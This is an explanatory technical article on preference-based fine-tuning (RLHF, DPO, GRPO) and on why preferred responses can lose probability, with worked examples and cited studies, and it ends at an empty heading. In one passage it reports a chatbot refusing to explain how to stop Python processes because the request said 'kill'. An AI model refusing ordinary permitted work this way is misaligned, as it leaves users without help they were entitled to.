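# Correction and forgetting in preference-based fine-tuning: what it means when a language model loses confidence in its earlier behaviour

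## What is the difference between correcting a model and making it forget?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the preference stage as working largely on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

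Preference-based fine-tuning makes some responses more likely and makes others that the model used to produce less likely. This is correction if the lost behaviour was a mistake, and forgetting if it was worth keeping. The fall in probability can look the same in both cases, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. For the input "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.6 to Sydney, 0.3 to Canberra and 0.1 to all other tokens together. To write text, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and repeats the step. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution over actions a policy, and the word is also used for language models under training. "Confidence" here means only the probability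 that the policy assigns to a token or response in its context, so the model in this example is confident in Sydney, which is the wrong answer.

The probabilities come out of a function called the softmax. The network first computes a score $z_i$, known as a logit, for each token $i$, and the softmax converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one, and any probability one token loses goes to the others. If an update lowers Sydney's logit by about 1.79 and leaves the rest alone, Sydney drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The other tokens share the lost 0.4 in proportion to what they already had, so Canberra rises to 0.6 and the remaining tokens rise to a combined 0.2. Real updates change weights that all tokens share, so they move many logits at once, and the lost probability may not follow those proportions.

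The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt also sum to one. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unintentional Unalignment* that when preference training makes a preferred response less probable, other responses, possibly bad ones, must become more probable.

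Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network to raise the log-probability of each token in an example answer. The probabilities of other tokens fall only as a side effect. Lambert gives the example of a pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. After supervised fine-tuning, it answers that the capital is Paris.

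Preference data explicitly identify the response that training should make less likely. Each item contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). A person, another model or an automatic checker supplies the label. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

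### Measuring change against the old model

Before preference training, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model, most often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The log-ratio of a token or response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is negative when the model's confidence in that token or response has fallen.

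Suppose training in the Australian example lowers Sydney's probability from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises Canberra's from 0.3 to 0.7, while the remainder stays at 0.1. Sydney's log-ratio is $\ln(0.2/0.6) = \ln(1/3)$, about −1.10. Canberra's is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about +0.85, and the remainder's is zero.

To describe the change in the whole distribution with one number, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, weighted by the new probabilities:

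$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the old and new distributions changes it to about 0.40, so it is not a true distance. Lambert explains that the order shown above, with the new policy first, heavily penalizes the policy for placing probability where the reference model had little. Summing over every possible long response is infeasible, so training programs sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios.

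### Three training methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the comparisons into a score and then trains the policy to score well. The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r$ and the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one, so that equal rewards give an even chance and a reward gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons under this assumption, let the policy generate responses, and adjust it to maximise

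$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for this KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text that judges compared, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Most RLHF implementations still had a penalty of this kind in 2026, according to Lambert. Whether it also protects good behaviour from forgetting is a separate, empirical matter.

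Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known exact solution of the penalised problem, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would require a sum over all responses. But the equation also works in reverse. Solved for the reward, it gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and the reference model alone. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, that is, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus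 $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it, and $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are as before. The formula has no explicit KL term because the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

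Each DPO update has two parts. One pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up, and the other, called the negative gradient, pushes that of $y_l$ down. Both are scaled by the same weight, which is large when the log-ratios rank the pair incorrectly and shrinks towards zero as the correct ranking becomes secure. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, called the margin, it can improve even while preferred responses lose probability, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

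Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares a model's answers with one another. For each question the policy generates a group of responses (64 in the original experiments, on a model of 7 billion parameters), and each response receives a reward. In that work the rewards came from a reward model. For mathematics, a program now often checks the final answer, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule: 1 if the answer matches the known solution, 0 if not. The advantage of response $i$ in a group of size $G$ is its reward relative to the group:

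$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert covers, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions on which almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong.

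When GRPO uses a single reward per response, every token in the response gets the same advantage, including the correct steps of a solution that fails. The update raises each token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Once a token's probability has moved too far in that direction from its value under the slightly older policy that generated the responses, clipping stops the update from pushing it further.

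*DeepSeekMath* also added a KL penalty against the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.04. Later work treats the penalty as optional; *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits it. The reference model can change during training. *DeepSeekMath* tried an iterative form of GRPO in which the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so a log-ratio measures only the change since that round began.

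*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO with a common formula, in which each method moves the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability of its training tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but it is negative for rejected responses in DPO and for responses that score below their group's average in GRPO. GRPO samples its responses from the model being trained (on-policy data), while DPO usually uses a fixed collection, often written by other models (off-policy data).

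### What takes the place of the lost behaviour

A negative coefficient lowers the probability of a response whether the response was good or bad, so judging the effect requires looking at what becomes more likely instead. Training corrects the model when it replaces behaviour with something better, and makes the model forget when it replaces good behaviour with something worse.

Razin and colleagues make a similar distinction for preferred responses that lose probability. They call the loss benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse. The definitions of correction and forgetting extend this distinction to any behaviour, whether or not it appeared in a preference pair.

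Lowering the probability of a wrong answer is therefore not enough to correct a model. If the probability of "Sydney" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the whole 0.4 goes to "Melbourne", the model has replaced one error with another. Whether a behaviour is good or bad also depends on the prompt. Lambert reproduces a 2023 exchange in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to stop all the Python processes on a server, apparently because the user had written "kill". Training that moves probability from that refusal to a useful answer corrects the model. If the user had asked for help with killing a person, the same shift would be forgetting.

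The probabilities in the Australian example are not enough to distinguish correction from forgetting. In the example, the model moves from Sydney to Canberra, the correct answer. If the two city names were swapped and every number stayed the same, the model would move from the correct answer to the wrong one.

| | Sydney gives way to Canberra | Canberra gives way to Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
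| Canberra | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.2 |
| All other tokens | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Log-ratio of the token that was favoured before | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| KL divergence of new from old | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
| DPO loss if the label prefers the rising city (β = 0.1) | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.60 |
| Change in the probability of the right answer | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Verdict | correction | forgetting |

The values for Sydney and Canberra swap between the columns, as intended. Below them, only the last two rows differ, and both depend on the fact that Canberra is the capital. The DPO loss row is perhaps the most uncomfortable for a developer watching a training run, because the loss improves just as smoothly in the right-hand column, where Sydney is labelled as the better answer, as it does with the correct label.

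The measures in the table share this limitation with every formula that uses only the probabilities and treats the tokens as interchangeable labels. Exchanging the names only changes which token carries which pair of probabilities, so any such formula, including entropy and the KL divergence in either direction, must return the same result before and after the exchange. A formula could treat the token Canberra differently from the token Sydney, but then someone has written into it which answer is better, and that information comes from outside the two distributions.

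Training therefore needs some signal about quality, which could come from the preference labels, finer credit for individual tokens, the model's own confidence, the form of the loss, or the distance from the old model. A label carries a judgement about the response, though that judgement may be wrong. Confidence and distance are computed from the same probabilities as the figures in the table, so they can help only to the extent that they correlate with quality in real models. Such a correlation may well exist, since real training runs are less symmetrical than the two-city puzzle, but finding it requires an independent test of quality.

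### The other meaning of "unlearning"

In machine learning, "unlearning" usually means deliberately removing the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model, though the word could also naturally describe a model's loss of an old habit during preference training. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists motives for unlearning that include privacy, copyright and laws that give people a right to have their data erased. The task uses a forget set, whose contents the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its performance should not change.

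Correction and unlearning share some methods. Negative preference optimization, a well-known unlearning method, takes the DPO loss and drops the term for the preferred response, so training only pushes the model away from the text in the forget set. But the standards of success are quite different. Qin and colleagues test their own method on questions about invented authors. The model is supposed to forget that one of these authors writes in English. After training, it replies that her newest books are typically in Chinese, and Qin and colleagues count this as a success. By the definitions above, the change would be forgetting, because a false answer has replaced a true one.

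The loss of confidence considered here is undirected. The model becomes less confident in its earlier behaviour as a by-product of learning from preferences, without anyone having specified a forget set.

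## Why can preferred responses lose probability along with rejected ones?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Suppose both responses to a prompt start with a log-probability of −100, and training takes the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The margin has grown by 20, so the loss has fallen, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response. If training had instead taken them to −90 and −110, the loss would have been the same.

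The loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall but doesn't require it to. Whether it falls depends on how much changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of the other.

### Gradients that overlap

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one entry per model parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Write $g_+$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $g_-$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

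$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta c\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad c = \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_l)-\rho(y_w)]\big)$$

where $c$ is the weight that shrinks as the ranking becomes secure. A gradient-descent step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C(g_+ - g_-)$, with $C = \eta\beta c$. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is roughly the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

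$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_+\|^2 - g_+\cdot g_-\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\left(g_+\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\right)$$

The preferred response loses probability when $g_+\cdot g_-$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) derives this condition and uses the term "gradient entanglement" for how each response's change depends on the other's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin change of $C\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so three outcomes are possible.

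| Size of $g_+\cdot g_-$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\|g_+\|^2$, below $\|g_-\|^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\|g_-\|^2$, below $\|g_+\|^2$ | rises further | rises |

A dot product is the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the preferred response loses probability when the cosine exceeds $\|g_+\|/\|g_-\|$. If the two gradients are equally long, this can't happen. If the rejected gradient is twice as long, a cosine above 0.5 is enough. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would explain why both log-probabilities so commonly fall together. They can also rise together. When Yuan and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities drifted upwards in a run with Mistral 7B and downwards in one with Llama-3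 8B.

One source of overlap is text that the two responses share. Suppose a prompt asks for the mood of a tweet, and the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one "Negative sentiment". At the first word, the update raises one token and lowers the other in the same context, as intended. At the second word, the preferred half of the update raises "sentiment" while the rejected half lowers it, in two contexts that the model treats almost alike. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". Each push is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so the downward push is twice as large as the upward one (0.2 against 0.1). The probability of "sentiment" therefore falls on balance, and this lowers the probability of the whole preferred response.

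For a simplified model with directly trainable logits, Yuan and colleagues prove that a preferred response can lose probability when it differs from the rejected one by a single token. In the preferred response, the tokens before the difference keep their probability, the differing token becomes more probable, and every token after it becomes less probable. If the shared ending is long enough, these losses outweigh the gain. The proof assumes that the shared tokens are at least as probable in the preferred response as in the rejected one.

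They tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, which has about 100 million parameters, using tweets and answers of the kind just described. When the answers were single words, the preferred answer became more probable. Its probability fell when both answers ended in "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

But in both runs with shared endings, the preferred answer lost probability even though the gradients never met the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. The condition describes one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas real training takes many finite steps on batches of pairs, usually with an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. The condition is therefore better for explaining why preferred answers can lose probability than for predicting whether they will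 in a particular run.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a rejected token can also lower the probability of tokens that appear in neither response. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It appears even in a model with four tokens.

Let tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and let the logits be independent, so that training can change each one without disturbing the others. The log-probability of D is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

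$$\log p_D = z_D - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $\log p_D$ is $1-p_D$ with respect to D's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers $\log p_D$ therefore subtracts 0.95 from D's logit and adds 0.80 to A's, 0.10 to B's and 0.05 to C's.

In the softmax, these changes multiply A's numerator by $e^{0.80}$, about 2.23, and B's by only 1.11. Dividing by the new total, about 1.96, gives probabilities of 0.907 for A, 0.056 for B, 0.027 for C and 0.010 for D. B has lost nearly half its probability, although only D was penalized. B's logit rose, but A's rose far more, because a gradient step on the log-probability gives the largest boost to whatever was already most likely. In the earlier Sydney example, the update changed only one logit.

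For a very small step, token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_D$$

which comes to 0.605 here. Only A clears that bar. If all four tokens had started at 0.25, the bar would have been zero, and the same unit step against D would have raised each of the others to about 0.30.

The outcome also depends on which token receives the penalty:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
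| After a step against D | 0.907 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| After a step against A | 0.752 | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| After a paired step, B up and D down | 0.702 | 0.238 | 0.044 | 0.016 |

Penalizing the favourite token, A, spreads probability among the alternatives, while penalizing a rare token, such as D, concentrates probability on A. The step against D is also much larger, because the gradient of a rare token's log-probability is longer. The gradient's squared length is 1.56 for D and 0.055 for A.

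Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for logistic regression, which is a softmax on top of a linear model. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most probable of the other outputs always gains. They describe the other parts as trends, with the squeeze stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised output is less probable. They use this to explain why DPO on off-policy data so often lowers the probability of nearly every response. Responses written by people or by other models tend to have low probability under the policy, which is where a negative gradient squeezes hardest. Responses sampled from the policy itself are more likely to have high probability.

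To test the idea on language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other responses to the same prompts, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers. Every response they tracked lost probability during DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell faster than the preferred answer itself, which training directly pushed up.

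At each position of the preferred answer, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the token the model ranked first at that point in training. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Because they identified the top token again at each measurement, the rise shows that the distributions became more peaked, but not that any fixed answer became more likely.

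They also tested the suspected cause by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer rare when the penalties began. The probability of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, the modified model won 47 per cent of comparisons against an ordinary one before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47 to 60 per cent. This is decent evidence that the rarity of rejected responses matters, though it comes from small models and automated judges.

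B, however, was a bystander in the step against D, whereas in DPO the preferred response gets a push of its own. The last row of the table shows what happens when training raises B and lowers D together. The two gradients on the logits are

$$g_+ = (-0.80,\ 0.90,\ -0.05,\ -0.05), \qquad g_- = (-0.80,\ -0.10,\ -0.05,\ 0.95)$$

and in their difference everything cancels except +1 for B and −1 for D. A's boost disappears, and B climbs to about 0.24.

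B doesn't meet the entanglement condition for losing probability, because $g_+\cdot g_-$ is 0.505, well below $\|g_+\|^2$ at 1.455. With independent logits, $\|g_+\|^2 - g_+\cdot g_-$ always equals $1 - p_B + p_D$, which can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove similarly that when only the last layer of a language model can change, training on a single prompt with one-token responses never lowers the preferred token's probability. The squeezing effect can therefore lower the probability of responses that training doesn't directly raise, but it can't lower the probability of a preferred token that training does directly raise unless the logits are coupled in some way.

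### Coupling through shared parameters

A language model has no independent logits, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland express this by splitting the effect of one training step into factors. If the model takes a step on the input $x_u$, the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens after another input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

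The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the update to the logits given by the loss. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the gap between the predicted distribution and the target. $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix that measures how strongly the logits for the two inputs move together when the parameters change, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. In the four-token example, $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix, so the update for each logit changes only that logit. In a real network, it also changes the logits of other tokens and logits in other contexts. DPO adds two such terms, one for each response, with opposite signs and different matrices.

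Razin and colleagues analysed the coupling at the network's output. A model turns its input into a hidden embedding $h$ and has an unembedding vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in its vocabulary. The logit of $z$ is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$. Training can therefore raise a token's logit by changing its unembedding or by changing $h$, but changing $h$ also changes every other logit.

For a pair of single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. In an invented example, the preferred token is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and their unembeddings differ only along a direction that encodes negation, where "No" sits at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. Moving from "Never" towards "No" therefore means moving away from negation. A unit move of $h$ in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2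 and "Yes" by +1. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, they end at about 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. The preference loss has improved because "No" is now about eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but "Yes" has become the most likely token.

The theorem for the general single-token case adds the two routes together. Write $\pi_w$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_z$ for the current probabilities of the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token. The preferred token's log-probability then changes at the rate

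$$\lambda\Big[m - (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,W_w\cdot W_l - \sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_z\,W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive weight from the loss and $m$ collects terms that are never negative:

$$m = (1-\pi_w)\|W_w\|^2 + \pi_l\|W_l\|^2 + (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\|h\|^2$$

The last term of $m$ is the gain from the four-token example, $1 - p_B + p_D$, multiplied by the squared length of the hidden embedding. It comes from changing the unembeddings and always pushes the preferred token's probability up. The two subtracted terms come from moving the hidden embedding. The first is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens to which the policy already gives high probability lie in the direction $W_w - W_l$, as "Yes" does in the invented case. By a companion theorem, each other token's log-probability grows at a rate that depends on its alignment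 with the same direction, $W_z\cdot(W_w - W_l)$, plus a quantity common to all tokens.

Responses of many tokens have a hidden embedding at every position, and the positions interact. Besides the effect of the first tokens' unembeddings, Razin and colleagues find a downward pressure on the preferred response equal to

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\;h^+_k\cdot h^-_{k'} \;-\; \sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\;h^+_k\cdot h^+_{k'}$$

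Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response and token $k'$ of the rejected one. The coefficients range from −2 to 2 and measure how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. They were mostly positive in the three models tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they are positive, the pressure is strong if the rejected response's embeddings resemble the preferred response's, and weak if the preferred response's own embeddings align with one another.

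The first sum is the last layer's share of $g_+\cdot g_-$, and the second is its share of $\|g_+\|^2$. So Razin and colleagues broke down the same quantity that Yuan and colleagues identified, and showed which internal similarities make it large.

The theorems' main simplification is that training can change each hidden embedding freely, as if it were a parameter, an assumption known as the unconstrained features model. In a transformer, the same layers produce all the hidden embeddings, so changing one also changes others in ways the theorems leave out. The theorems also assume a vanishingly small learning rate, a milder idealisation because fine-tuning usually takes small steps. The CHES score, a similarity measure derived from the theorems, predicted displacement in ordinary fine-tuning, so the simplified model seems to capture much of what causes it.

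Coupling may also bring back the squeezing effect. The paired step protects B because the upward and downward pushes act on the same logits and largely cancel. In long responses, the two pushes act in different contexts and interact only through $\mathcal{K}$, so they may not fully cancel. The remaining negative gradient could then squeeze probability towards the model's most likely token at each position, and away from the preferred response wherever it contains a less likely token. Ren and Sutherland leave the detailed analysis of this case to future work.

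### Interference between training pairs

Pairs with different prompts can displace one another's preferred responses. In the single-token setting, Razin and colleagues derive how another pair, with prompt $\tilde x$, preferred token $\tilde y_w$ and rejected token $\tilde y_l$, affects the preferred token for prompt $x$. The effect is a positive weight multiplied by $h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$, the similarity of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, and by

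$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w=\tilde y_l] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y_w\mid x)$$

where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Let "Yes" be the preferred answer to $x$, with a current probability of 0.70, while "No" has 0.05. A second pair that prefers "No" to "Yes" gives $\alpha = -1 + 0.70 - 0.05 = -0.35$ and pushes "Yes" down. A pair with the opposite preference gives +0.35 and helps.

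A pair that doesn't contain "Yes" can also lower the probability of "Yes". If the pair prefers "Sure" to "Never", and the policy gives these words probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01 on prompt $x$, then $\alpha$ is −0.19. Raising the probability of "Sure" on one prompt also raises it on similar prompts, which takes probability from the other words there, including "Yes".

Prompts are usually similar to one another. Razin and colleagues computed $h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$ for prompts from one set of opinion statements in three models, and every value was positive. Each pair's influence is divided by the number of pairs in the dataset, so a single pair has little effect, but thousands that favour the same few words can add up. This would explain Tajwar and colleagues' (2024) observation, as reported by Razin and colleagues, that displacement gets worse as the number of training examples grows.

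### The averaging argument

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, offer an explanation that needs no gradients at all. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

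and a KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio can't be positive. It is zero at the start of training and below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. The divergence here has the reference model first, the reverse of the order in the RLHF penalty, and in the Australian example the average log-ratio is about −0.40.

Any training that changes the policy, for better or worse, must therefore lower the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model it started from. If a developer samples such answers and sees their mean log-ratio fall, the fall doesn't indicate whether the model has improved.

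The argument concerns the average over responses, so preferred responses can still gain probability. In the Australian example, Canberra gained while the average fell. If both responses in every pair are fresh samples from the reference model, the identity fixes only their joint average. With a divergence of 1 nat, that average is −1, so the preferred responses could have a mean log-ratio of +1 and the rejected ones −3.

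Rafailov and colleagues concede this in the 2024 paper and add a condition that extends the argument to the preferred responses. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. If that fine-tuning succeeds perfectly, the preferred responses are themselves a sample from the reference model, so their average has to fall. This is an idealisation, because a model fine-tuned on one preferred answer per prompt will still spread its probability over many others.

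Experiments with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries fit the account. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. In a run without supervised fine-tuning, the preferred summaries kept positive log-ratios and the average had no clear trend. Ren and Sutherland also found that longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the decline steeper. However, their theory predicts this too, because longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked.

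The argument doesn't apply to preferred responses from other sources. It also doesn't show which individual responses will lose probability, or why one preferred response would lose nearly all of its probability while others gain. The same average drop can come from small losses across many responses or large losses in a few, depending on how the responses are coupled.

### What the single-prompt experiments rule out

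Researchers have also attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, long responses, prior supervised fine-tuning, the similarity of the two responses and off-policy data. Razin and colleagues tested several of these explanations at once by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, using models of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters. The preferred token's probability still fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. The largest drop was in Llama-3-8B, where the probability of a preferred "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

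Limited capacity isn't necessary for displacement, because a model with 8 billion parameters has the capacity to learn one word. Interference between pairs isn't necessary either, since there was only one pair, and neither are shared endings, since one-token answers can't have them. Displacement also appeared in models that had skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, so the averaging argument's special condition isn't required. All of these factors may still make displacement worse in larger runs, and both a theorem and an observation support this for the number of training pairs.

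The same result counts against squeezing as a complete explanation. "Yes" was already the model's most probable token, at 0.99, and if the logits were independent, penalising any other token would have raised its probability further. Its probability fell even though training also pushed it up directly, and movement of the hidden embedding is the obvious candidate for the cause.

Similarity between the two responses can still explain the loss, but only if it means similarity of embeddings. "Yes" and "No" are opposites to a reader, yet a model may represent them similarly because both are one-word answers to the same kind of question. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure that Razin and colleagues trace to Pal and colleagues (2024), didn't predict displacement on a general instruction dataset. This needn't contradict the tweet experiment, where the answers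 were identical except for one word, because pairs of open-ended answers rarely match that closely.

The evidence on off-policy data is mixed. Ren and Sutherland give a good reason why rejected responses should do more damage when the model did not generate them, and their intervention supports it. But Razin and colleagues found the preferred responses lost probability when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests using the models' own responses, and gained probability when they used responses from other models. Both responses were refusals in over 70 per cent of the self-generated pairs, so the two datasets differed in how similar the paired responses were as well as in their source. The result still shows that on-policy sampling does not always prevent displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of negative gradients to GRPO, which trains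 on the model's own samples.

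## Where does the lost probability go?

If a preferred response loses probability to a paraphrase of itself, users may never notice, and Razin and colleagues would call the displacement benign. The displacement is catastrophic if the probability goes to a response with the opposite meaning, because training has then made the model more likely to say the opposite of what was labelled as preferred.

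*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a pair from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 compared answers from several language models. The preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". If training makes both less likely, this is harmless when the model now writes "Dan took a Coke from the cooler", but harmful when it writes that Dan bought the Coke in a shop.

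Often the probability spreads over many responses of mixed quality. If $q(y)$ is a judge's score for response $y$, the net effect on a prompt is

$$\Delta Q = \sum_y \big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\,q(y)$$

The differences in brackets sum to zero, so $\Delta Q$ is zero whenever probability moves only among equally good responses, no matter how much moves. The drop in the preferred response's probability is only one term in $\Delta Q$.

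### One-word answers

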